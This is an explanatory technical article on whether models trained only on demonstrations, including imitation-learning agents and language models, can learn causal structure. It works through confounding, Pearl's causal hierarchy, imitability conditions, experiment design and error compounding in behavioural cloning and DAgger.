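# Can models trained only on demonstrations learn causal structure well enough to act on it?

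## What a demonstration contains and what acting on it requires

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from records of someone else using it. Engineers use it to train robots and self-driving cars, mostly for tasks where recorded human skill is plentiful and good performance is hard to score numerically. Large language models also get most of their training through a kind of imitation, since they learn to predict text that people have written. A program trained only by imitation does not experiment. It receives records of what others did and what followed, and then has to act, sometimes in circumstances that nobody recorded. Researchers disagree about how much such a program can learn about cause and effect, partly because "demonstration" covers very different kinds of records and "learning causal structure" covers several different achievements.

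### Demonstrations and policies

A demonstration is a record of what someone else observed, did and brought about. For example, an overhead film of a cook at a grill shows the flame and the meat, the cook's hand on the knob, and the finished steak. The person or program whose behaviour is recorded is called the expert, however good or bad the performance. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) writes a demonstration as a sequence s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T, where s is the state of affairs at each moment and a is the action the expert took. The results of an action appear in later states.

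A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, such as "turn the knob down when the fat flares". The simplest way to get one from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes as reducing the problem to supervised learning. The engineer takes every pair of observation and action from the film, treats the cook's action as the correct answer, and adjusts a neural network until its predictions match. At the grill, the program predicts what the cook would do in response to what it observes, and does that. The training doesn't use any information about whether the steaks came out well.

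The cook may also rely on things the film leaves out, such as the smell of burning fat. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, simulate such a case. An expert steers an ant-like robot through a maze and knows which way the robot faces. The imitator has only a compass, which gusts of wind disturb. During training, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns because the wind affects both, so the imitator learns to turn by the compass and walks into walls when the wind changes.

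A new wind puts the imitator out of distribution, meaning in conditions that its training data did not cover. The same would happen to a program that had to cook over charcoal after watching a cook use only gas.

### Causal models, interventions and confounders

To state precisely what the imitator got wrong, one needs a way of writing down causes. A structural causal model is a graph of causes with an equation that fixes each variable from its direct causes and noise, where the noise stands for everything the model omits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a gas grill as an example, with the noise left out for simplicity:

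- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the variables for the connection, the igniter and the meat are each 0 or 1. The graph has an arrow from each variable on the right side of an equation to the variable on the left side.

An intervention, written do(X = x) in Pearl's notation, sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine its value. For example, someone might pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match, which fixes the flame at low whatever the knob setting. To work out the consequences, we replace the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and keep the other equations unchanged. If the gas is connected, the igniter pressed, the meat on and the knob at 3, the meat would normally come out well done. Under do(Flame = 1) it comes out rare, and the gas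 level stays at 3, because an intervention changes what lies downstream of it and nothing upstream. Seeing a low flame without intervening, however, gives us evidence about the knob.

This difference matters most when there is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together without either causing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives the example of people who sleep in their clothes, who tend to wake up with a headache because alcohol leads to both. Among people who drank the same amount, the association disappears, and undressing a drunk friend will not prevent the headache.

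### Three things to learn

A program could learn three kinds of causal knowledge from the film of the cook, and learning one is weak evidence that it has learned another.

**What causes the expert's action.** A cook turns the knob down because the fat flares. Other things the cook sees may accompany the movement without prompting it, just as a dashboard brake light comes on when a driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues divide the expert's observations into causes of the action and "nuisance variables", and they argue that a model imitating the expert must rely only on the causes to keep matching the expert when circumstances change.

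To outdo the cook, or to serve a customer who wants the steak done differently, a program needs an estimate of what its actions cause. For example, turning the knob down lowers the flame, which leaves the meat rarer. In symbols, the program needs the probability of an outcome Y given do(X = x), where X is the action. A clone can reproduce every movement of the cook's hand without having any estimate of this probability.

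**How to find out causes in a new case.** A person facing a grill with unlabeled knobs can try each knob in turn and watch the burners. This procedure is a policy, so an expert can demonstrate it. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the idea. The expert in the paper first intervenes on every variable in a small system, do(X₀ = x₀), do(X₁ = x₁) and so on, then uses the results to push a chosen variable as high as possible. A program that copies this expert need not have been trained on the new system's causal structure, but it does need the habit of testing and some skill in using the results. To make the test harder, the researchers had variable D influence variable E, which never happened in training. The argument holds only if the program is free to intervene once it is in use.

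### A clinic with 200 patients

An invented example shows how much these kinds of knowledge can differ. A doctor sees 100 severe patients and 100 mild ones and treats mostly the severe ones.

| Patients | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |

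Treated patients recover less often than untreated ones (58% against 70%), even though treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points among severe patients and by 10 among mild ones. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs here because severity is a confounder, meaning that it makes treatment more likely and recovery less likely.

To find out what treatment does, one has to ask what would happen if everybody got it. Half of the 200 patients are severe, so each group's recovery rate counts for half:

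- P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%
- P(recovery | do(not treat)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%

The raw comparison uses the wrong weights. Severe patients make up 80% of the treated group and 20% of the untreated group because of how the doctor assigned treatment.

Suppose several programs learn from these records. A perfect clone that sees severity treats 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, and 64% of its patients recover, the same as the doctor's. It has learned how severity affects the doctor's decisions, but not whether the treatment works. A clone that cannot see severity can only copy the overall treatment rate, so it treats half of its patients at random, and 62.5% recover. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a learner that perceives less than the expert may copy the expert's behaviour and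 still fall short of the expert's results. A program that takes the raw comparison as the treatment's effect treats nobody, and 55% recover, the lowest rate of all. A program that has worked out the treatment's actual effect treats everybody, and 70% recover.

The correct calculation assumed that the patients were severe or mild before the doctor treated them, which the table does not show. Its counts could be the same if a nurse had recorded severity a week after treatment and the treatment itself had made people worse. Severity would then be one of the ways the treatment acts, so averaging over it would be a mistake. With no other confounder, the right comparison would be 58% against 70%.

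It also depended on the doctor's inconsistency, because the figure of 30% comes only from the 20 severe patients who went untreated. If the doctor had treated every severe patient, a learner could only guess what happens to them without treatment. This is a general problem with demonstrations, because people tend to pick experts for their reliability. Bareinboim and colleagues give an extreme example in which the physician gives the better of two treatments only to the oldest fifth of patients, none of whom recover, so the better treatment has a recovery rate of zero in the records.

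Finally, the severity column has to exist. Without it, the 200 records are compatible with a treatment that helps and with one that harms.

### Passive learning from other people's experiments

Suppose the doctor had instead tossed a coin to decide each patient's treatment and recorded the results. Each group would contain about as many severe patients as mild ones, and on average about 70% of the treated and 55% of the untreated would recover. A reader who chose none of the treatments could still get the right answer by comparing the two figures, without a severity column or any further assumption about what severity does.

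Writers often merge the distinction between passive and active learning with the distinction between observational and interventional data. Learning is passive if the learner had no part in choosing the data, and active if the learner chooses interventions and sees their results. Data are observational if nobody set the variables from outside, and interventional if they record anyone's interventions and their results. The reader of the notebook learns passively from interventional data. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange, 2025) merges the two distinctions by defining observational data as data "passively collected without intervention or manipulation". Bareinboim and colleagues likewise count watching other agents as a form of seeing rather than doing, on the ground that the learner does not know what those agents perceive or want. That is fair for the doctor in the table but too strict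 for the notebook, whose first page explains the coin.

For a learner who wants to know about recovery, the prescriptions in the table are observational data, because severity, one of the usual causes of treatment, still determined who got it. This is true even though the doctor acted deliberately and the patients were actually treated. Whether an action is observational or interventional depends on what determined it, and a single demonstration may contain both kinds.

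Much of the dispute about language models is over whether training on text limits them to observational data. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the formal theory of causation, has argued that systems which only fit a model to observed data can learn only associations, whatever quantity they optimise. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, accept the theory but reject that conclusion because ordinary text is full of interventions. Their example is *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where Alice drinks from a bottle and shrinks, then eats a cake and grows. Lampinen and colleagues make the same observation about scientific articles, whose experimental data remain interventional when someone reads them. Researchers can also supply records of interventions deliberately. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists*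 (2025), the language model GPT-4o received such records without the reasoning used to choose the interventions.

A learner that has interventional data may still fail to use them. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small language models on artificial worlds and tested them on 50 that resemble the patient table, in which a hidden confounder made two quantities move in opposite directions although raising one raised the other. Increasing the share of interventional examples in training, from none to all, did not make the models better at getting the direction right. The records supplied with the question mattered far more. A model given four records of interventions on the relevant variable got the direction right in 41 worlds. A second model, trained by the same recipe but given four observational records, got it right in only 7, as expected, since those records pointed the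 wrong way. More worrying, a third model given two records of each kind was right in 18 worlds and had the direction backwards in 19. These are tiny models in synthetic worlds, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model has learned what experiments showed just because they were in its training data.

### The chain and the fork

The patient table had two causal readings, one with severity before treatment and one with severity after it. A simpler example with three variables has the same ambiguity. In the chain X₁→X₂→X₃, X₁ causes X₂, which causes X₃. In the fork X₁←X₂→X₃, X₂ causes both X₁ and X₃. Suppose X₁ is the needle of a barometer, X₂ is the air pressure and X₃ is a storm. The fork is correct, because low pressure moves the needle and brings the storm. But someone who knew nothing about weather and had only a long table of readings might propose the chain, in which the needle's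 movement lowers the pressure.

This person's view is consistent with the table. Both graphs imply that needle and storm vary together and that they become independent once the pressure is known. The chain builds the joint probability as P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁) P(x₃ | x₂), and the fork builds it as P(x₂) P(x₁ | x₂) P(x₃ | x₂). The first two factors multiply to P(x₁, x₂) in either case, so both graphs can produce exactly the same sets of frequencies.

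Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences in observational data. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, showed how to check this by comparing the graphs. In the wording of *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), two graphs are equivalent if and only if they share the same skeleton (the links without their arrowheads) and the same v-structures (places where two arrows meet at a variable and their starting points have no link between them). The reversed chain X₁←X₂←X₃ is therefore equivalent to the chain X₁→X₂→X₃ and the fork X₁←X₂→X₃. The graph X₁→X₂←X₃ is not, because it has a v-structure at X₂. In data from that graph, X₁ and X₃ are independent until one learns X₂.

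Setting X₁ shows whether the chain or the fork is right. Under the chain, pushing the needle changes the chance of a storm, and P(x₃ | do(x₁)) equals P(x₃ | x₁). Under the fork, pushing the needle has no effect on the storm, so P(x₃ | do(x₁)) equals P(x₃). A passive learner can get this answer from a record of someone else pushing the needle, but not from every record of an experiment. If the expert only set X₃, say by seeding clouds, the needle and the pressure would behave as before under either graph, so even a long record of these interventions would not show which graph is right.

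## Proofs about what recorded data can settle

No number of barometer readings can distinguish the chain from the fork, because both graphs produce the same readings. Theorists have generalized this observation in several ways, and their results hold for any training method and any amount of data. Each proof's implications for demonstrations depend on its assumptions about the records and the learner.

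### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, match with seeing, doing and imagining. For the clinic's treatment, they are:

- **Association**, P(y | x). How often do treated patients recover? In the patient table, 58% of the time.
- **Intervention**, P(y | do(x)). How many patients would recover if everybody got the treatment? There the answer was 70%.
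- **Counterfactual**, P(yₓ | x′, y′). A certain patient went untreated and did not recover. Would she have recovered with treatment?

Counterfactual questions can stay open even after a perfect experiment. Suppose a large trial assigned severely ill patients to treatment by coin flip, and 50% of the treated and 30% of the untreated recovered. The treatment might help 20% of patients and harm nobody, or it might help 50% and harm 30%. Both fit the trial exactly. Among untreated patients who did not recover, treatment would have helped two in seven in the first case and five in seven in the second. A larger trial would not settle which is true, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. A program that only has to choose the better treatment on average does not need the answer.

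### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues say that a higher level "collapses" into a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. If intervention collapsed into association, we could answer every question about what actions do from a large enough table of observations. They proved that collapse almost never happens, in the sense that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models has zero probability of having one.

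Collapse never happens between association and intervention. For any model, another model generates the same observational data but predicts different results for interventions. When the variables are associated, this second model can have a single hidden variable that determines all of them. In the clinic example, the hidden variable would be some trait that fixes how ill a patient is, whether the doctor treats and whether the patient recovers. The 200 records would look the same, but the treatment would have no effect.

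The reverse mistake is also possible. In an example adapted from the same paper, two fair coins are tossed for each patient. The patient gets the treatment if the coins match, and recovers if the first coin lands heads. A treated patient also recovers if the first coin lands tails and the second heads, but this never appears in the records because patients whose coins don't match go untreated. Half of the treated and half of the untreated recover, which makes the treatment look useless. If everyone got it, three quarters would recover.

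Answering a question about interventions therefore requires knowledge from the intervention level or above. This doesn't rule out learning passively from other people's experiments, such as the clinic's coin-toss notebook, or inferring effects from observational data with added assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result, and much of their paper is about inferring effects from observational data plus a graph. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved a related theorem that causal inference without substantive assumptions works only for a "meager" set of models, which in topology means a negligibly small set.

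### Assumptions that restore an answer

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) point out in *Causal Inference* that causal inference always needs assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics. If the causal graph is known and the confounders are measured, one can estimate an effect by comparing cases with the same confounder values and then averaging over those values, as in the clinic example.

A known graph sometimes helps even with a hidden confounder. Suppose the treatment works only by raising the level W of a drug in the blood, and the hidden confounder affects W only by way of the treatment. One can then estimate how treatment changes W and how W changes recovery, and combine the two:

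P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) Σ_x′ P(y | w, x′) P(x′)

*Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives complete methods for deciding which causal questions can be answered from a graph and the accompanying data. The methods require a graph, however, and several graphs usually fit the same data.

**Instruments.** An instrument is a variable that changes the treatment, has no connection with the hidden confounder, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. For example, the clinic's pharmacy might sometimes run short. On well-stocked days the doctor treats 70% of patients and 66.5% of all patients recover, while on short days the doctor treats 30% and 60.5% of all patients recover. Treating 40 more patients in every hundred produces 6 more recoveries, so the treatment raises the recovery rate by 6/40, or 15 percentage points, the same effect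 as in the patient table. This calculation doesn't need the severity column, but it does require that shortages occur regardless of how ill patients are, and that the patients who go untreated because of them are typical of the rest.

In imitation learning, an instrument can help recover the expert's own policy. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of airline staff who set profit margins. The fares in the records also move with operating costs, which the staff did not know when they chose the margin. The recorded action is

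a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + ε_t

where π_E is the staff's policy, s_t is the recorded state, u_t is what only the staff knew (seasonal patterns, for instance) and ε_t is the effect of costs. Because costs persist, earlier fares contain information about today's ε_t. A clone that predicts today's fare from the history h_t therefore learns the cost noise as if it were part of the policy.

If today's noise is independent of the noise k steps ago, the history up to that point can serve as an instrument, because it helps predict the present state but is unrelated to today's noise. The learner looks for a policy π whose errors average zero whatever the old history was, that is, E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0. The result is the best estimate of the staff's intended decision given the history, though not of what the staff privately knew. The engineer has to know k or an upper limit on it, and the noise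 has to be additive. A large k makes the instrument weak, because old history predicts little about the present.

**Time order.** Film usually shows what happened first. If pressure always drops before a storm, the storm did not cause the drop. But time order cannot rule out a hidden common cause. The economist Clive Granger defined X as a cause of Y if the past of X improves predictions of Y that already use everything else known. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) uses this test to select the inputs that determine a car's speed, and notes that the test finds the true causes only if the records include every variable that may influence the target. In a table without a pressure column, the barometer needle would pass the test as a cause of storms.

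The form of the equations can also help. Samsami and colleagues mention LiNGAM, an algorithm that can recover the true graph from observational data if all effects are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve. It would be hard to confirm that both conditions hold in a kitchen or on a road.

Data from several environments can stand in for an experiment. Suppose two weather stations are alike except that the barometer needle at one is bent and reads low. If storms are equally common at both, the needle does not cause storms. The bend can be accidental, but the learner must know that the stations differ in no other way that matters.

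### When a copier can match the expert

Demonstrations often don't record outcomes, and without them a learner can't work out how good an action is from any causal graph. It can still sometimes match the expert by copying. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a model of a hospital where a drug helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms the others. Doctors cannot see the resistance, but they usually prescribe the drug when a patient has a symptom that only resistant patients show. Giving the drug to everybody would save 25% of patients, and giving it to nobody would save 40%. By the model's numbers, the doctors save 44%, and a clone that sees the symptom would save the same share without any information about the drug's effects.

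*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) shows when an expert's performance is imitable, meaning that the records determine a policy that reproduces the expert's distribution of outcomes in every model compatible with the causal graph. Behavioural cloning is enough if the imitator sees everything the expert's decision depended on and no hidden confounder affects that decision.

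When the imitator observes less than the expert, whether performance is imitable depends on the causal graph. Let X be the action and Y the outcome. Performance is imitable if and only if some set Z of variables, all observed by the imitator before it acts, makes X and Y independent in the graph after every arrow leaving X is deleted. This means that once Z is known, anything else that influenced the expert must have no bearing on the outcome. The imitator should then choose actions with the expert's own frequencies given Z, P(x | z).

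A copier that cannot observe severity fails this test, because severity influences both the doctor's decision and the recovery. It treats half of each group, so 40% of its severe patients and 85% of its mild ones recover. Its overall recovery rate is therefore 62.5%, compared with the doctor's 64%. If the doctor had instead based the decision on the colour of the patient's folder, and colour was unrelated to health, the copier would have matched the doctor's recovery rate without observing the colour.

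The loss can be much larger. Zhang and colleagues consider drones that film a highway from above, recording the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail lights that drivers react to. In a simplified version, every variable is 0 or 1, and the driver's correct action depends on both the recorded traffic Z and the tail light L. Given Z, the light is equally likely to be on or off. The driver always acts correctly and earns a reward of 1. A clone that perfectly reproduces P(x | z), the distribution of the driver's actions given the recorded traffic, earns only 0.5 on average because it doesn't observe the light.

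An imitator can do worse by using every input it has. In another of their highway examples, the records also include the braking of a car in the left lane. This car reacts to the tail light and to the weather, and the weather also affects the reward. Braking is therefore a common effect of two hidden variables, and knowing the value of a common effect makes its causes dependent. An imitator that uses the braking makes its own action depend on the weather in a way that the driver's action did not. In a simulation, the reward distribution differed from the expert's by 0.0018 for the policy that ignored the left-hand car and by 0.2937 for the policy that used all inputs.

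A negative verdict means that copying fails in at least one model with that graph, but it doesn't measure how large the loss is. The learner may still be able to match the expert in another way. If the records include a variable that carries all of the action's influence on the outcome, the learner may be able to work out how its choices would change that variable and then reproduce the variable's usual frequencies. Success depends on the actual probabilities as well as the graph. A learner with interventional data may even do better than the expert, as a reader of the coin-toss notebook would.

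Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extended the criterion to tasks with several decisions in a row. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) treats cases where some independences hold only in certain circumstances. The main practical difficulty with all of these results is that someone has to supply the graph, including the places where the expert may have known more than the camera recorded.

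### What a robust agent must have learned

A copier that matches the expert in familiar conditions may still fail when conditions change. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) start from an agent that copes with such changes and ask what it must have learned. They measure its performance by regret, the gap between its expected result and the best achievable one. They also assume the agent is told what has changed, which strengthens their conclusion because it makes the agent's task easier.

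A homeowner with storm shutters illustrates how the proof works. Closing the shutters carries a loss of 1, and a storm with the shutters open carries a loss of 4, so closing them is better when the chance of a storm exceeds one quarter. An outsider tells the homeowner that with probability p someone will force the air pressure down, and that otherwise someone will prevent any storm. The chance of a storm is then p × P(storm | do(low pressure)). If the homeowner starts closing the shutters at p = 1/2, P(storm | do(low pressure)) must be 1/2. Repeating this with the barometer needle in place of the pressure would show whether moving the needle changes the chance of storms. The outsider could thus infer a causal model from the homeowner's decisions alone.

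Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, the best policies under every mixture of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of the variables that influence the agent's utility. Policies that are only nearly the best still determine an approximate model, though it may miss weak causal links. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret when regret is small. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to find good policies under these interventions.

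Under the proof's demanding conditions, the agent must cope with interventions on every variable in its environment, and its decision must not affect the outcome by changing that environment, just as closing shutters does not cause a storm. The proof therefore doesn't cover treating a patient or steering a car, although Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended. An agent that handles only a few interventions may need only a partial model.

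For a program trained on demonstrations, the theorem mainly sets a limit. It shows that a robust agent has learned a causal model, not that training on demonstrations will produce one. Richens and Everitt say that if the training data do not identify the causal model, the agent cannot learn it and therefore cannot generalize. A homeowner who has seen only barometer readings and storms cannot know whether to close the shutters when a child pushes the needle down. Better training would not help, because the readings are consistent with both answers.

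### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a companion result about new goals instead of new conditions. Their world model is a table of transition probabilities, giving the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent receives goals made of up to n steps in sequence, and it succeeds at each with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. From its choices alone, an outsider can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

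√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

This follows from how the agent chooses between two incompatible goals, such as making a certain transition happen more than 60 times in 100 attempts or at most 60 times. A capable agent picks the more likely goal, so the number at which its preference switches gives an estimate of the transition's probability. For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error in this estimate is at most 0.24 when n = 11 and 0.075 when n = 101. Longer plans require a more accurate model. The same paper proves that an agent that handles only goals one step away need not have learned these probabilities at all.

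The result assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, and it shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it. Richens and colleagues also tested this in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agent on recorded sequences of random actions, and the world model they extracted became more accurate as the agent learned to reach more distant goals. Passive learning succeeded here, since the agent did not choose those actions, but random actions are a kind of experiment, and experts rarely act at random.

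New goals also require less causal knowledge than new conditions do. Suppose the needle and the pressure always change within the same recorded time step. An agent can plan well using a table of how both change after each of its actions, without knowing which one causes the other to change. It needs to know that if someone tampers with the needle. So a program that follows a wide range of instructions in a familiar setting has shown some understanding of what its actions do, but it may still lack the causal knowledge it would need if the setting changed.

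### How many experiments identify a graph

When observational data fit several causal graphs, experiments can identify the right one. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) proves how many are needed for N variables, assuming no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, no bias in which cases enter the sample, and enough data in each experiment to detect every independence. If each experiment can randomize only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough and sometimes necessary. If an experiment can randomize any number of variables independently, the figure drops to log₂ N, rounded down, plus one. For 1,000 variables, this is 10 experiments instead of 999.

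Testing many pairs at once reduces the number of experiments needed. To find the direction of a link, an experimenter has to randomize exactly one of the two variables. With eight variables labeled 000 to 111 in binary, the experimenter randomizes all those whose first digit is 1 in the first experiment, those whose second digit is 1 in the second, and those whose last digit is 1 in the third. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so these three experiments test every pair. But randomizing variable 111 every time hides whatever normally causes it, so the experimenter adds a fourth round, observing without randomizing anything.

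Observational data can reduce the number of experiments needed. Eberhardt (2012), in *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery*, shows that a single experiment can distinguish the chain, the fork and the reversed chain if it randomizes the middle variable, which is air pressure in the barometer example. The needle stops varying with the pressure if the chain is right, the storms stop varying with it if the reversed chain is right, and neither happens if the fork is right. Pushing the needle would show whether the chain is right, but it would not distinguish the fork from the reversed chain. More generally, Eberhardt conjectured that the number of experiments depends on the largest group of variables that all have direct links to one another, and Alain Hauser and Peter Bühlmann later proved this.

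The learner does not have to run these experiments itself. The binary scheme is fixed in advance, so a passive learner could recover the same graph from someone else's recorded results. For experiments on one variable at a time, Eberhardt and colleagues note that choosing each experiment based on earlier results cannot improve the worst case. The recorded interventions do have to cover the right variables, and an expert who is cooking or driving has no reason to make sure they do.

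### Acting without the full graph

A learner often needs much less than the whole graph. Suppose someone had a machine that could raise the air pressure and wanted to prevent a storm. The chain and the fork predict the same effect on the storm, because P(x₃ | do(x₂)) equals P(x₃ | x₂) under both. They differ only about the needle, which doesn't matter here. The reversed chain predicts a different effect, since it makes the storm the cause of the pressure, but time order excludes it if pressure always falls first. The learner can then act on passive observation plus one modest assumption, without knowing whether the chain or the fork is correct.

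Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this idea into a procedure. They start with all candidate models that fit the observations and look for an intervention, normally the one with the lowest cost, for which two candidates predict different results. They carry it out on the real system, discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result, and repeat until no permitted intervention below a chosen cost separates the remaining candidates. If the true model was among the original candidates, every remaining candidate correctly predicts the result of every permitted intervention below that cost, including those never tried.

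They also prove a limit on learners that only have observational data. If two candidates disagree on 40% of the permitted interventions, any single answer must be wrong on at least 20% for one of them, no matter how many observations there are. But the guarantee depends only on which candidates survive, not on how the interventions were chosen. A passive learner could therefore apply the same stopping test to recorded experiments to check whether they are sufficient for its intended actions.

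The experiments in the paper use images of three handwritten digits, in which the first digit indicates whether to look at the left or the right one. The task is to say whether the indicated digit is 5 or more. In the training images, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green. Image classifiers trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers recoloured or swapped a single digit, the classifiers were wrong 26% of the time, because they had learned to rely on colour instead of shape. Giving one digit in ten a random colour during training reduced the error rate to 3%.

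Khanzadeh and colleagues then used their procedure to identify what image information 18 networks used. With colour changes limited to half of the full range, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image. All the resulting certificates were correct whenever the candidates included the true description of the network.

The procedure can fail without warning when the true description is not among the candidates. Three of the networks had a hidden bypass, so changing a certain internal signal had no effect, although every candidate predicted one. Because the candidates agreed about that signal, testing it would not have helped the procedure choose between them. When the permitted interventions included changes to the signal and the cost limit was doubled, 97% of the runs on these networks ended in a false certificate. Twenty further interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these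 false certificates.

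## Proofs about what happens when an imitator acts

A clone that predicts the expert's actions well on recorded data can still behave badly, because its own actions affect what it sees next. If a driver keeps the car near the middle of the lane, nearly every recorded frame shows the road from there. When a clone trained on those frames steers slightly wrong, the next frame shows the road from closer to the edge. The clone has seen few examples of that view, so its next action is likely to be worse. This is covariate shift, a difference between training and use in how often each input occurs, caused here by the clone's own actions.

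### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a task has T steps, with a loss between 0 and 1 at each step, and the clone disagrees with the expert with an average probability of ε per step in the states the expert visits. If the clone kept seeing the same states as the expert, it would make Tε mistakes on average, or one mistake when ε = 0.01 and T = 100.

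The inputs stay the expert's only until the first mistake, which leads to a much larger bound:

- Before its first mistake, the clone is in the same states as the expert. The chance that it has made a mistake by a given step is therefore at most the sum of its error rates up to that step, which cannot exceed Tε.
- After its first mistake, the clone may be in states that no recording covers, and low training error does not limit what it does there. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step.
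- The expected extra cost at any single step is therefore at most Tε. Over T steps it is at most T × Tε = T²ε.

In the example, T²ε is 100, so the clone may get every step wrong. This happens if it always errs at the first step and never reaches the other 99 recorded states, where it would match the expert perfectly. Its average error over the recorded states is still 1 in 100.

Other arrangements are less extreme. If the clone has a 1% chance of erring at each of 100 steps and a single mistake spoils everything after it, the expected number of bad steps is about 37. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction problem in which a second mistake can undo the first, and the formula for it gives about 29. Even 29 is far more than the one mistake expected from the training error.

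### The DAgger algorithm

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is to collect the expert's advice in the states that the learner reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
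4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

When the clone drifts towards the edge of the lane, the expert labels those frames with the steering that would bring the car back. Engineers can let the expert drive for part of each early round, so a poor first policy does not fill the data with states a better one would never visit. But the simplest version, in which the learner acts alone from the second round on, often performed best.

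To see why this makes the bound linear in T, let ε now be the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine that the learner acts for the first few steps and the expert does the rest. Handing over one step later adds at most u times the learner's chance of a mistake at that step. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end adds up T such amounts:

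J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where J is the expected total cost. If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 2, the bound on the extra cost in the example is 2 instead of 100. If one wrong turn can send the car over a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

The training rounds reduce the learner's error in its own states. In each round, the newest policy runs, the expert corrects its actions in the states it reaches, and the corrections are added to the training data. Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies does nearly as well in its own states as the best single policy does on all the states collected. The proof assumes a well-behaved (strongly convex) training loss. It does not establish how low that best policy's error is, and the error may be higher if the policy has to cover recoveries as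 well as normal driving than if it covered only normal driving.

In DAgger, the learner's behaviour determines which states the expert labels, so the learning is not passive. But the learner is only told what the expert would do, so it can succeed without estimating what its own actions cause. The method needs an expert available to label those states, and experiments have measured how demanding this is. Researchers also dispute how much of the trouble with real clones comes from covariate shift and how much comes from causal confusion, in which a clone relies on something that correlates with the expert's action but does not cause it.

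### When cloning avoids the horizon penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that behavioural cloning can sometimes avoid the penalty for long tasks without any further help from the expert. They measured error over whole demonstrations instead of single steps. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result for a learner that picks one policy from a set Π after seeing n demonstrations. The learner picks the policy that gives the expert's recorded actions the highest probability, which engineers call minimizing the log loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

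D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies in the set and D is the Hellinger distance between the clone's runs and the expert's, which is 0 if the two produce the same runs equally often. For any score between 0 and 1 that depends on the whole run, the clone's average is at most D below the expert's. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, D is about 0.06, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

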